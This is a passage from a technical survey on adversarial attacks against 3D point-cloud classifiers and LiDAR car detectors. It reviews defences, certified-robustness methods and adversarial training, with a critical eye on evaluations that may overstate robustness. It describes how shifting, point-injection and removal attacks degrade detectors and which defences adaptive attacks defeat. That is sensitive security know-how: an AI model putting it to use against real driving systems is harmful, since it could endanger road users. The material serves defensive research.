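Figures are comparable only within a row. The figures for undefended DGCNN range from 14.6% to 45.6% because the studies used different attacks, budgets and numbers of points. None of the four developers reports testing their own method against an adaptive attack.

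### 3D-ANC: fixed directions for each class

A normal classifier learns one vector per class in its last layer and chooses the class whose vector best matches the object's features. 3D-ANC sets these vectors in advance so that all pairs are equally far apart, at the widest angle possible. For K classes of unit vectors,

$$w_i \cdot w_j = -\frac{1}{K-1}\qquad (i \neq j)$$

The angle is 120 degrees with three classes and 91.5 degrees with ModelNet40's 40 classes. Networks trained for a long time on balanced data approach this arrangement without being constrained to, an effect called neural collapse. Point-cloud datasets are unbalanced. ModelNet40, for example, has about 900 chairs and fewer than 90 bowls. 3D-ANC therefore imposes the arrangement and lets it rotate only as a whole.

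One loss pulls each object's features h towards the vector of its class. After ten passes through the data, a second loss pulls h towards the average features of its own class, h̄_k, and away from those of the most similar wrong class, h̄_k′:

$$L_{FDL} = -\cos(h, \bar h_k) + \cos(h, \bar h_{k'})$$

This helps with pairs such as desks and tables, which have nearly the same geometry. The method needs no attacked clouds, and DGCNN's clean accuracy rose from 88.9% to 90.9%. *3D-ANC* gives these results for DGCNN:

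| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training on IFGM | 3D-ANC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFGM | 0.0% | 22.7% | 84.3% |
| C&W shifting | 34.6% | 28.6% | 84.2% |
| Point addition | 27.4% | 30.3% | 69.9% |
| Point removal | 69.6% | 59.1% | 84.6% |
| AdvPC | 4.3% | 2.5% | 81.3% |
| KNN | 12.5% | 5.5% | 80.4% |
| GeoA3 | 4.8% | 4.5% | 31.9% |
| SI (the attack called SIA above) | 2.5% | 3.7% | 28.4% |
| HiT | 70.1% | 65.6% | 78.5% |

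The low scores under GeoA3 and SI show that these attacks still move objects across class boundaries easily. PointCutMix, a simpler method that mixes points from two objects during training, scored higher on both, at 53.8% and 41.9%.

The high scores may partly reflect how the attacks work. Changing only the last layer and its loss raised PointNet's accuracy under IFGM from 1.6% to 78.5%, a surprisingly large gain for a network that was never trained on attacked clouds. Most of the other attacks minimise a class term plus a distance penalty with a fixed weight. If a new last layer made all the scores ten times smaller, the predictions would stay the same, but the class term would have a tenth of its former weight relative to the penalty, and the attack would stop earlier. The researchers tuned the attack settings on a small validation set, and tuning them separately for the new layer would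 rule out this explanation.

3D-ANC also removes outliers before classification, while the adversarially trained baseline doesn't. The comparison therefore reflects the outlier filter as well as the difference in training, and the filter can interfere with the gradient, as it did in DUP-Net.

### MRPD: learning from images and text

MRPD starts from a model that connects 3D shapes with images and text. Gu and colleagues train two prompts, short lists of vectors that the model receives along with its input, instead of retraining the whole model. They found that ten vectors worked best for the point encoder and three for the text encoder.

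Three teachers guide this training. An image encoder looks at depth pictures of the object, in which many 3D perturbations lose their effect. A text encoder supplies features for the class names, and a stronger 3D model supplies features from the clean cloud. A teacher's example counts only if the true class is among the teacher's top k guesses, which keeps clear mistakes from reaching the student. The total loss learns how much weight to give each teacher:

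$$L = \sum_{m \in \{\text{image, point, text}\}} \big(e^{-\lambda_m} L_m + \lambda_m\big)$$

A larger λ reduces that teacher's influence, and the second term stops the model from ignoring all three teachers. The teachers are used only during training, so they add no computing time at inference.

MRPD's training data include PGD-attacked clouds, although Gu and colleagues present the method as an alternative to compute-intensive adversarial examples. Removing the image teacher or the 3D teacher lowered average robust accuracy by only about two percentage points, and adversarial training without any teachers reached 65.9%, so much of the robustness probably comes from the attacked clouds. On ScanObjectNN, MRPD was 3.2 points more accurate than adversarial training under attack but 4.7 points less accurate on clean objects.

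Some of the test attacks were weak. PGD lowered the undefended model's accuracy only from 71.0% to 63.8%, whereas it reduced ordinary PointNet's accuracy to zero in the 2021 study by Sun and colleagues. MRPD also shows the second symptom of obfuscation. When Gu and colleagues repeated the eight attacks with clouds optimised against PointNet++, six did more damage than the direct versions. Under AdvPC, MRPD scored 40.0% against the direct attack and 26.4% against the transferred one. The adversarially trained baseline shows the same pattern on five attacks, so the cause may be the attack settings more than MRPD. Either way, 72.6% overestimates MRPD's accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge. The transferred attacks alone lower the average to 65.7%, although some of those clouds may contain larger changes.

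### APC: a counter-perturbation for every point

APC leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a small repair network in front of it. For each point, the repair network combines information about its neighbours with a summary of the whole object and predicts a correction C. The classifier then receives

$$\tilde x = x' + C(x')$$

*APC* trains this network on pairs of clean and attacked clouds. The training loss combines the usual classification loss, the Chamfer distance between the repaired and clean clouds, and the difference between their features inside the classifier. Repairing a cloud takes 2 milliseconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for IF-Defense, an older method that optimises each cloud separately.

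Training on a wider variety of attacks improved robustness considerably. Versions trained on a single attack averaged 86.2% on that attack and 74.8% on the others. With the same total amount of training data, PointNet's average over all eleven attacks rose from 75.5% with one training attack to 82.2% with two and 84.7% with three. Part of that rise comes from testing on fewer unseen attacks, but the version trained on three attacks still averaged about 85% on the eight it had not seen, with both PointNet and DGCNN.

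APC's robustness depends less on outlier removal than that of other defences. The supplement to *APC* reports that without the outlier filter, PointNet with APC still scored 83.9%, while DUP-Net dropped from 72.3% to 55.3%. Adding the filter to the adversarially trained PointNet raised its score from 76.1% to 78.5%, which narrows APC's lead from 8.6 points to 6.2.

The same repair network can also protect classifiers it wasn't trained with, though not equally well. DGCNN averaged 81.5% accuracy with a repair network trained with PointNet. PointNet scored 77.2% with one trained with DGCNN, below the 80.6% it reached with IF-Defense.

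However, the attacks targeted the classifier without APC in front of it. Once APC had repaired the cloud, PGD did not reduce PointNet's accuracy, which was 86.7% under attack and 86.6% on clean data. DUP-Net's upsampling stage had also looked helpful until Sun and colleagues computed the gradient through it. APC's repair network is also differentiable, so the same test is straightforward.

### MAPR: stable predictions under small deformations

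MAPR rests on the idea that a network should react little to changes that preserve an object's surface geometry. Alonso and colleagues first give the network 17 extra numbers for each point, which describe local curvature and the average position and density of its surroundings at four scales. They then rotate and jitter each cloud slightly and penalise any change in the predicted class probabilities, from p to q:

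$$L_{cons} = \frac{D(p, q)}{\lVert \Phi(X) - \Phi(X')\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

D measures the difference between the predictions, and Φ stands for the 17 extra features. The penalty for a change in prediction is largest when these features have barely changed.

The features don't fully match the theory behind them. Twelve of the 17 are averaged coordinates, which change when the object rotates. The four density values, as the paper defines them, are always 1, because they come from multiplying a matrix whose rows sum to 1 by a list of ones. The averaged coordinates may still help for a simpler reason, since averaging over neighbours partly cancels shifts in different directions.

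MAPR trains without adversarial examples, about twice as fast as adversarial training. On ModelNet40, its average robust accuracy was higher than adversarial training's on four of five networks, by margins from 2.6 points on CurveNet to 20.8 on PointNet++, and 0.3 points lower on DGCNN. The adversarial training baseline may have been easy to beat, because its training attack had an L2 budget of 0.05. If that budget applies to the whole cloud, spreading it evenly over 2,048 points moves each one by only 0.001.

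The gains were smaller on scanned objects. MAPR's DGCNN averaged 32.3% on the hardest version of ScanObjectNN, compared with 34.5% after adversarial training. It scored 7.2% under PGD with a limit on each coordinate, and none of the five MAPR networks exceeded 26.4% under that attack.

The ModelNet40 results also call for caution, because all five MAPR networks did worse under a transferred attack, optimised against several other networks, than under 20 steps of PGD with a limit on each coordinate. PointNet++ scored 47.5% under the transferred attack and 61.8% under PGD. The paper doesn't state the test budgets, so the transferred attack may have been larger. The PGD attack may also have been too weak, since Sun and colleagues used 200 steps.

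### Which claims need an adaptive test

The low scores are already informative, because a stronger attack would not raise MAPR's 7.2% on scanned objects or 3D-ANC's 28.4% under SI. The high scores would show robustness against an attacker who knows about the defence only if they held up under an attack on the complete defence.

| Claim | What the attack would have to include |
|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues' combined system, 83.5% on average | Gradients through the reconstruction network, with the filter as a mask |
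| 3D-ANC, 80.9% | A distance penalty tuned for the new last layer, with the filter as a mask |
| MRPD, 72.6% | More and stronger gradient steps, started from the transferred clouds that already work |
| APC, 83.4% | Gradients through the repair network and the classifier together |
| MAPR, 65.7% on DGCNN | Gradients through the 17 extra features, with hundreds of steps and a stated budget |

Evaluations should also run each attack with increasing budgets until accuracy approaches zero, to show that the attack isn't getting stuck. Hybrid training alone adds nothing to the network that could hide the gradient, so it needs no special attack. It does need to be tested with attacks computed directly on the trained network, instead of adversarial point clouds generated against another PointNet.

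## Mathematical guarantees for point-cloud classifiers

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget changes a network's prediction for a given point cloud. Experiments can't prove this because they cover only some of the possible attacks, and a stronger one may exist, as it did for DUP-Net. The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test objects that a network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Unlike robust accuracy, it is a lower limit on accuracy against the best attacker.

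The guarantee holds only within the stated budget, so a proof for 50 changed points doesn't cover 60. It also shows only that the prediction stays the same, not that the prediction is correct. A network that labelled every object a car would be certifiably robust to all attacks, which is why certified accuracy counts only correct labels. A failed proof doesn't mean that a successful attack exists, since most proofs rely on cautious estimates.

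### PointGuard: votes from random subsamples

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) certifies classifiers against moved, added and removed points. It draws many random subsamples of k points from a cloud of n points, classifies each one and chooses the most common label. If an attacker has changed only a few points, most subsamples contain none of them.

Let p₁ be a lower bound on the probability that a random subsample receives the winning label, and p₂ an upper bound for the runner-up. The prediction can't change after an attack on r points if

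$$\text{moved: } 1-\frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} < \frac{p_1-p_2}{2},\qquad \text{removed: } 1-\frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} < p_1-p_2,\qquad \text{added: } \frac{\binom{n+r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}-1 < p_1-p_2$$

The experiments used point clouds of 2,048 points and subsamples of 16. If an attacker moves 30 points, about 21% of the subsamples contain at least one of them. In the worst case, all of these switch from the correct label to the runner-up, so the correct label needs a lead of more than 42 percentage points. The required lead is 26 percentage points if the attacker adds 30 points and 21 if the attacker removes 30. Even when every subsample votes for the correct label, the guarantee covers at most about 86 moved points, because more than half of the subsamples must contain none of them.

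On ModelNet40, PointGuard had a certified accuracy of 69.7% for 30 moved points, while an attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended PointNet to 0%. For 50, 100 and 150 removed points, PointGuard's certified accuracies were 73.4%, 64.3% and 53.5%. DUP-Net had scored only three to four percentage points higher than these against one removal attack, and it offered no guarantee.

PointGuard estimates the probabilities from 10,000 subsamples, and each certificate has up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. A vehicle that scanned ten times per second and classified 20 objects per scan would need two million network runs per second, and could produce a wrong certificate every 50 seconds on average.

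Randomized smoothing, the standard certificate for images, adds random noise to every coordinate and takes a vote over many noisy copies. It certified 0% of the objects against 30 moved points, but the comparison made this almost inevitable. A moved point could jump across the cube, a distance of 3.46, so certifying an object against even one moved point required a radius of 3.46. At the noise level used (σ = 0.5), the classifier would have had to label all but about two in a trillion noisy copies correctly. Smoothing is better suited to small shifts of every point, and it can't handle added or removed points because it needs an input of fixed size.

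### PointCert: fixed groups

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides a point cloud into m groups without randomness. It writes each point's coordinates as a string of text and applies a hash function, which always turns the same string into the same random-looking large number. The remainder after dividing this number by m determines the point's group. The network classifies each group separately, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

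An added or removed point alters only one group, and therefore at most one vote. Moving a point amounts to removing it and adding another, so it can alter two. If the winner has M₁ votes and the runner-up M₂, the number of certified changes is

$$t = \left\lfloor \frac{M_1 - M_2 - b}{2\tau} \right\rfloor$$

where τ is 1 for added or removed points and 2 for moved ones. PointCert breaks ties by a fixed order of the classes, and b is 0 if the winner comes first in that order and 1 otherwise.

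Suppose 100 groups cast 70 votes for car, 20 for truck and 10 for other classes. The attacker does best by switching votes from car to truck, and each switch cuts car's 50-vote lead by two. Adding or removing a point can switch one vote, so after 24 such changes car still leads by at least 46 to 44. A 25th could produce a tie at 45, so the certificate covers 24 changes, or 25 if ties go to car. Moving a point can switch two votes, which cuts the lead by four. After 12 moves car still leads by at least 46 to 44, but a 13th could put truck ahead, so the certificate covers 12 moved points.

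Zhang and colleagues kept 10,000 points per ModelNet40 object and divided them into 400 groups of about 25. Certified accuracy was 79% when 50 points could be changed in any way. Without a defence, changing one of the 10,000 points reduced accuracy substantially, perhaps because a single distant point can supply many of PointNet's maxima.

PointGuard scored 0% in the same test, but it used subsamples of 256 points, a size chosen to match PointCert's accuracy on clean objects. At that size, its formula can't certify a prediction against more than about 26 moved points, however clear the vote. Smaller subsamples would raise that limit but lower accuracy on clean objects. PointCert has a similar trade-off, since using more groups gives more votes but leaves fewer points in each group.

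Neither method gives any guarantee against the standard shifting attack with ε = 0.05, which moves nearly every point. In PointCert, shifting a point by one millimetre changes its text string and usually puts it in another group.

### Certified counts on a real car

PointCert's limits look much weaker on LiDAR data because cars return few points. The table assumes groups of 25 points, a unanimous vote and ties that go to the correct class.

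| Object | Points | Groups | Certified additions or removals | Certified moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 object in the PointCert tests | 10,000 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Nearby car | 2,000 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Rear of a car at 20 m | 280 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Rear of a car at 60 m | 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Even the 60 or so points that the 2019 attack on a VLP-16 could reliably spoof exceed the limit for a nearby car. The hundred or so random points that get past pulse fingerprinting also exceed it. Groups of five points would allow more votes, but a network could hardly recognise a car from so few.

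A larger limit wouldn't cover the most direct attacks, because these certificates protect the label of an object that is already in the scan. If an attacker injects a complete car into a scan of an empty road, there is no original label to preserve. If the attacker removes all of a car's points, nothing remains to classify.

### 3DCertify: proofs about rotations

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) analyses PointNet's own calculations, whereas voting certificates treat the network as a black box. The paper's tool, 3DCertify, encloses all rotated versions of an object within linear bounds, carries those bounds through the network layer by layer, and checks whether the correct class has the highest score everywhere within the resulting bounds.

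For a rotation by θ around the vertical axis, a point p = (x, y, z) moves to

$$p + \theta\,(-y,\;x,\;0) + E$$

The first two terms are linear in θ, and the tool only has to bound the error E. For the point (1, 1, 1) and rotations of up to 90 degrees either way, E can lie anywhere from −2.47 to 1.23 in x and y, which is far too loose to be useful. For rotations of up to one degree either way, E stays below 0.0002. 3DCertify therefore divides a large range into two-degree slices and proves each one separately. Each extra axis multiplies the number of slices, so the range of provable angles shrinks quickly.

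| Rotation | Range | Correctly classified objects with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical axis only | ±60° | 95.7% |
| Two axes | ±10° | 73.9% |
| Three axes | ±5° | 58.7% |

The first row is the most relevant to driving, because cars on a flat road turn around the vertical axis, but these objects had only 64 points. Max pooling makes larger clouds harder to certify, since the tool has to bound the maximum of many uncertain values. For rotations of ±3 degrees without slicing, the certified share fell from 93.5% with 64 points to 37.1% with 1,024. The larger clouds may be no easier to attack, because looser bounds alone can make the proof fail.

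### Training for certificates

Lorenz and colleagues also tried to certify robustness to small independent shifts of every point, with ε = 0.01 per coordinate. This is about 2 centimetres on a car, less than the VLP-16's typical range error. The results depended heavily on the training method. The certified figures in this table are again shares of the correctly classified objects.

| Pooling and training | Clean accuracy, 64 points | Certified, 64 points | Certified, 256 points |
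|---|---|---|---|
| Max, ordinary | 85.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Max, adversarial | 84.4% | 22.2% | 3.2% |
| Max, provable | 77.6% | 91.4% | 84.7% |
| Average, adversarial | 80.1% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| Average, provable | 72.7% | 85.3% | 76.7% |

Provable training replaces each coordinate with the interval within ε of it, calculates the range of scores that could result, and adjusts the weights for the worst case in that range. It lowered clean accuracy by eight percentage points with max pooling, but about 71% of all objects were both correctly classified and certified, compared with 19% after adversarial training with one gradient step per update.

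The low certified share after adversarial training partly reflects the limits of the proof. The tool represents average pooling exactly but only approximates max pooling, and the certified share was much higher with average pooling. Some of the max-pooling networks' uncertified predictions may therefore also be robust.

The voting methods also depend on training. A network trained on whole objects often misclassifies an object when given only a few of its points, so PointGuard trains its network on subsamples and PointCert trains its network on groups. Smoothing needs training on noisy inputs for the same reason.

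Smoothing can also use random rotations in place of random noise. Chu, Li and Li (2022), in *TPC*, classify many randomly rotated copies of an object and certify rotations around a fixed axis up to

$$|\alpha| \le \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

where σ is the spread of the random angles and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 10 degrees and the two top labels have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certificate covers 12.8 degrees. For twists of up to 20 degrees, in which an object turns more the higher up one goes, certified accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 20.3% for 3DCertify. The higher figure comes with a small probability of error, whereas 3DCertify's proofs are deterministic.

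The best network depends on the axes of rotation. In *3DeformRS* (2022), another smoothing method, PointNet had by far the largest certified angles for rotations around the vertical axis. When a second axis was included, PointNet came last and CurveNet came first.

### A 2025 certificate for small shifts

*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) proposed FreqCert, a voting defence against attacks that move every point slightly. FreqCert links each point to its nearest neighbours and breaks the resulting network down into frequencies, from smooth overall shape to fine detail. It then draws 32 overlapping groups of 128 points, each from points with a similar dominant frequency, and takes a vote across the groups.

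On ModelNet40, FreqCert certified some objects up to a total displacement of 0.12. Spread evenly over 1,024 points on a car, this would move each point less than a centimetre. Under PGD attack, accuracy was still above 70% at a displacement of 1.0, so the guarantee covers only a small part of the robustness seen in experiments.

The stated guarantee also has a gap, because the certified radius depends on how far the points can move before they change groups, but not on the classifier. Points can move without changing groups, and their new coordinates could change the classifier's vote on a group near a decision boundary. Neither theorem states an assumption that rules this out. Without one, the figures are better read as showing when the groups stay stable than as certified accuracies.

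### Detectors and sensor fusion

A detector is harder to certify than a classifier because more than the label has to be correct. *LipSSD (2026)*, a study of image detectors, notes that a certificate must also account for the box's position, the matching of boxes to objects and later processing. One method, median smoothing, runs the detector on many noisy copies of the input and takes the median of each output. Its developers used 2,000 runs for a single detection.

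Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, applied median smoothing to LiDAR and camera detectors in the CARLA driving simulator. The "attack" was a change in the position of the car ahead, which either rotated by up to 30 degrees or moved between 10 and 15 metres away. They tested rotations in steps of 0.1 degrees, with 1,000 noisy copies at each step, and then bounded the results for the angles in between:

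$$q' = \Phi(-d),\qquad d^2 = (M_x/\sigma_x)^2 + (M_p/\sigma_p)^2$$

M_x and M_p measure how much the image and the point cloud can differ from the nearest tested step, and the σ values are the noise levels. If d equals 1, q′ is 0.16, so the median confidence at any angle is at least the lowest 16th-percentile confidence among the tested steps. The proof also assumes that the scene changes smoothly between steps, which the researchers checked by experiment.

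The table shows the share of 62 scenes certified over the full range. The first figure in each cell is for reporting the car with at least 0.8 confidence, and the second is for predicting a box that overlaps the true one by at least half.

| Detector | Sensors | Rotation, ±30° | Distance, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% / 0% | 27.4% / 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
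| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% / 53.2% | 61.3% / 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

FocalsConv shows most clearly why both figures matter, because it detected the rotated car in every scene but could put the box in the wrong place. Huang and colleagues conclude that fusion is more robust than a single sensor, though this depends on the range of rotation. For rotations of up to 20 degrees, SECOND's boxes were certified in all scenes, compared with only 69% for CLOCs. At 25 degrees, SECOND fell to 0%, while CLOCs stayed at 68%.

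COMMIT covers a car that really turns or brakes and that the sensors measure correctly, but it doesn't cover injected or missing points. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to such attacks by letting an attacker give any value to a limited number of pixels in both a camera image and a LiDAR depth image. Its method resembles PointGuard, with each subsample keeping 9,000 of 465,750 camera pixels and 1,000 of 465,750 depth pixels. More than half of the subsamples must avoid every altered pixel, so the guarantee can't extend beyond about 320 altered depth pixels even if the camera image is untouched. The driving task was to mark the drivable road in KITTI images, and the certificate applies to the label of each pixel, not to the detection of a car.

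## Experiments on adversarially trained driving detectors

Adversarial training raises the scores of driving detectors under attack, but some of the largest reported gains are implausibly large. Most of the evidence comes from Zhang, Hou and Yuan, who attacked eight detectors on KITTI and Waymo and then retrained them on attacked KITTI scans.

### How attacks on detectors differ

Unlike a classifier, a detector handles many objects at once and predicts seven numbers for each box: three for position, three for size and one for heading. An attack can make it miss an object, report one that isn't there or put the box in the wrong place. KITTI counts a car as found only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least 70% of the space they cover together. For a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, a box fails this test if it is 80 centimetres too far forward or 32 centimetres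 too far to the side.

Voxels complicate the attack because, as noted earlier, points that are averaged in a voxel share one gradient. For a voxel V with N points and the average f_V:

$$f_V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p_i \in V} p_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} = \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_V}$$

Zhang, Hou and Yuan consider the shared gradient a weakness of the attack, because the attack can't tailor the shift of each point. However, equal shifts are the most efficient way to move an average, so sharing a gradient barely weakens the attack while the points stay in their voxels. Points leaving their voxels is a bigger problem for the attack. SECOND's voxels are 5 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres high, so a horizontal shift of 10 centimetres always moves a point into another voxel.

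Zhang, Hou and Yuan tested this with PGD and a budget of 10 centimetres. When they kept every point in its original voxel, SECOND retained 98.6% of its clean mAP, because it also relies on which voxels are occupied. When they sorted the moved points into voxels again, it retained 93.8%. Reversing the direction of every shift lowered this to 70.8%. With voxels of 20 by 20 by 40 centimetres, SECOND retained 89.6% under the normal attack, while the reversed attack slightly improved detection, to 101.8%. The harmful direction therefore depends on the network. They kept the default voxel sizes and used reversed shifts against voxel-based detectors from then on, which affects their training results.

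### Eight detectors under three attacks

The shifting attack used 40 PGD steps and moved each point by up to 10 centimetres. The removal attack deleted up to 2% of the scan in ten rounds. The addition attack inserted copies of salient points, 164 on KITTI or 500 on Waymo, and moved each copy by up to a metre. The table gives mAP ratios on KITTI for shifts of 10 centimetres, removal of 2% and additions within 30 centimetres.

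| Detector | Type | Clean mAP | Shifting | Removal | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | Voxels | 69.6 | 70.8% | 67.9% | 85.5% |
| Voxel-RCNN | Voxels | 74.4 | 80.2% | 64.8% | 91.5% |
| PDV | Voxels | 75.9 | 61.6% | 48.1% | 64.1% |
| Part-A² | Voxels | 74.9 | 75.1% | 64.5% | 92.6% |
| PointPillars | Pillars | 67.2 | 7.3% | 65.1% | 89.8% |
| PV-RCNN | Voxels and points | 71.0 | 49.8% | 63.2% | 90.6% |
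| 3DSSD | Points | 71.5 | 19.1% | 57.8% | 68.3% |
| PointRCNN | Points | 72.6 | 14.4% | 68.5% | 72.9% |

PDV was the most accurate detector on clean scans but the weakest against attacks that removed or added points. It uses the number of points inside a proposed box to judge its confidence, so an attacker can influence that confidence directly by changing the number. In a scan of 100,000 points, removing 2% means removing 2,000 points, about as many as a nearby car returns, and the attack can take them all from objects.

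PointPillars collapsed under shifting because, besides each point's coordinates and brightness, it uses the point's offsets from the centre of its pillar and from the average of the pillar's points. With both offsets removed, it kept 64.3% of its mAP under the 10-centimetre attack. It kept 25.2% with only the offset from the average, and 11.6% with only the offset from the pillar's centre. Changing the pillar size made little difference. The offsets are probably vulnerable because a shift of a few centimetres hardly changes a coordinate of 30 metres but can double or reverse an offset of 5 centimetres.

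A larger budget didn't always make the addition attack stronger. SECOND's mAP was 53.6 when added points could move 50 centimetres and 60.4 when they could move a metre. Since the larger budget allows everything the smaller one does, the one-metre attack didn't find the worst case. Zhang, Hou and Yuan suggest that it moved the added points too far from the important points.

They also conclude that detectors are more robust on Waymo, whose scans are denser, but their results support this only for some detectors and attacks. Under shifting attacks, PDV's ratio rose from 61.6% on KITTI to 84.4% on Waymo, and four other detectors also improved. But the three weakest, PointPillars, 3DSSD and PointRCNN, did slightly worse on Waymo. Under removal attacks, PV-RCNN's ratio fell from 63.2% on KITTI to 44.9% on Waymo.

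### Attacks computed on other networks

Attacks computed on one detector often damaged others, which matters because a real attacker may not have the target's weights. On average, a detector kept 47% of its mAP under a shifting attack computed on itself and 72% under one computed on another detector. For removal attacks, which transferred almost completely, the averages were 62.5% and 61.3%, so detectors seem to rely on many of the same points.

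The transferred attacks were stronger than the direct ones against several voxel-based detectors. SECOND's ratio was 70.8% under the direct attack, 49.8% with shifts computed on PointRCNN, and 48.1% with shifts computed on a segmentation network, which labels every point in the scan. Part-A²'s ratio was 75.1% under the direct attack and 47.4% with shifts from the segmentation network.

This is one of the warning signs of gradient obfuscation described earlier, and it means SECOND's robustness to 10-centimetre shifts is at most about 48%. Zhang, Hou and Yuan acknowledge that voxel-based detectors appear robust partly because the attacks are weak, but still judge these detectors generally more robust than point-based ones.

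### Rotating the scan before detection

A simple defence is to transform the scan, run the detector and then reverse the transformation on the predicted boxes. Rotating attacked scans by 22.5 degrees raised PointPillars' mAP ratio from 7.28% to 59.52%, and enlarging them by 2.5% raised it to 52.13%. A 2.5% enlargement moves a point 40 metres away by one metre, so the points fall into different pillars and the attacker's tuned offsets no longer match them.

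Zhang, Hou and Yuan then let the attacker compute the shifts on the transformed scan. With rotation, PointPillars' ratio was now only 7.66%, almost the same as with no defence. Against the defence that adds random noise, the attacker averaged the gradient over many noisy copies of the scan. They tested seven transformations this way, including flipping, rounding, random sampling and outlier removal, and none raised any detector's ratio by more than about three points. Outlier removal lowered SECOND's ratio from 70.8% to 61.4%.

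A rotation chosen at random for each scan would be harder to predict than a fixed one. But the attacker could average the gradient over many angles, as the adaptive attack averaged it over noise.

### Adversarial training against each attack

The researchers generated each attacked training scan in a single step to save time. For shifting, they moved points by at most 5 centimetres, half the limit used in testing. For removal, they deleted 2% of the points, and for addition, they inserted 164 points within 5 centimetres of existing ones. They trained a separate version of each detector for each attack and also tried a balanced version called BAFT (balanced adversarial focal training), described below. The table gives mAP on KITTI for shifting, and each cell lists ordinary training, adversarial training and BAFT, in that order.

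| Detector | Clean scans | Scans shifted by up to 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.64 / 65.62 / 70.35 | 49.30 / 84.99 / 77.27 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 74.36 / 73.19 / 76.61 | 59.67 / 69.71 / 78.42 |
| PDV | 75.91 / 71.65 / 74.34 | 46.77 / 87.61 / 76.61 |
| Part-A² | 74.85 / 72.68 / 74.12 | 56.22 / 83.29 / 82.11 |
| PointPillars | 67.22 / 64.69 / 65.16 | 4.90 / 47.16 / 44.94 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.03 / 73.31 / 75.23 | 35.37 / 60.53 / 67.48 |
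| 3DSSD | 71.48 / 69.90 / 71.33 | 13.63 / 34.67 / 31.81 |
| PointRCNN | 72.62 / 70.94 / 72.27 | 10.49 / 38.36 / 35.24 |

Adversarial training raised the average mAP under attack from 34.5 to 63.3 and lowered average clean mAP by about two points. The results for 3DSSD and PointRCNN are the easiest to believe. Both detectors gained more than 20 points under attack, lost less than two on clean scans and still did much worse on attacked scans than on clean ones.

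The gains against removal were mostly modest. PDV's mAP under attack rose from 36.5 to 58.1, but the other seven detectors gained only four points on average, and 3DSSD lost one. Clean mAP hardly fell, and with BAFT it rose for all eight detectors, by 2.2 points on average. Training on scans with missing points seems useful even without an attacker, because ordinary objects are often partly hidden.

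Addition training helped six detectors and badly damaged the other two. PointRCNN's clean mAP fell from 72.62 to 36.93, and its mAP under addition attack fell from 56.80 to 30.35. 3DSSD's clean mAP fell from 71.48 to 36.00. These are the only two purely point-based detectors, so added points may interfere with how they select points to process, but a failed training run is also possible. The test attacks also seem to have allowed additions within one metre, 20 times the distance allowed in training, because the figures for ordinary training match the earlier results for that distance.

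### Balancing clean and attacked scans

BAFT computes the loss on the clean scan and on the attacked scan, and gives more weight to whichever is larger. It first turns the two losses into shares, which are higher for the easier version of the scan:

$$p_{clean} = \frac{e^{-L_{clean}}}{e^{-L_{clean}} + e^{-L_{adv}}},\qquad p_{adv} = 1 - p_{clean}$$

A formula borrowed from focal loss, a method that makes networks concentrate on hard examples, turns each share into a raw weight:

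$$\tilde w = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\ln p + \zeta$$

The exponent γ controls how strongly BAFT favours the harder version, while ζ keeps the other weight from reaching zero. Zhang, Hou and Yuan set γ to 2 and ζ to 0.5. BAFT then divides both raw weights by their sum, and the total loss is

$$L_{total} = w_{clean}\,L_{clean} + w_{adv}\,L_{adv}$$

Suppose the loss is 1 on the clean scan and 2 on the attacked one. The clean scan's share is then 0.731 and the attacked scan's is 0.269. The raw weights are 0.269² × 0.313 + 0.5 = 0.523 for the clean scan and 0.731² × 1.313 + 0.5 = 1.202 for the attacked one. Dividing by their sum gives final weights of 0.30 and 0.70, so the total loss is 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2 = 1.70, compared with 1.5 under equal weights.

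The name is slightly misleading, because a large gap between the losses makes the weights less equal. If the attacked scan's loss were 6 instead of 2, the clean scan's weight would fall to 0.08. The balance comes from giving clean scans more weight whenever the detector starts to do worse on them.

An experiment on PDV separates the effect of this weighting from that of including clean scans. Adding the two losses without weights gave an mAP of 73.59 on clean scans and 72.48 under attack. BAFT gave 74.34 and 76.61, so the weighting helped with both. Across all eight detectors in the shifting experiment, BAFT averaged a clean mAP of 72.4, slightly above the 72.1 of ordinary training, and 61.7 under attack. However, clean mAP fell for five of the eight.

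### Attacked scans that score higher than clean ones

After adversarial training, SECOND's mAP was 84.99 on shifted scans and 65.62 on clean ones. PDV and Part-A² also scored higher under attack than on clean scans, by 16 and 11 points. As with the removal-trained classifiers, these scores can't measure performance under the worst attack. An attacker could leave the scans unchanged, so SECOND's worst-case mAP is at most 65.62. Its score under attack was also 15 points above that of the ordinarily trained SECOND on clean scans, so the altered scans must have made the objects easier to find.

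Label leaking is one possible cause, because the attack computes its shifts from the true boxes and the training used one-step attacks. It may also explain similar results for classifiers.

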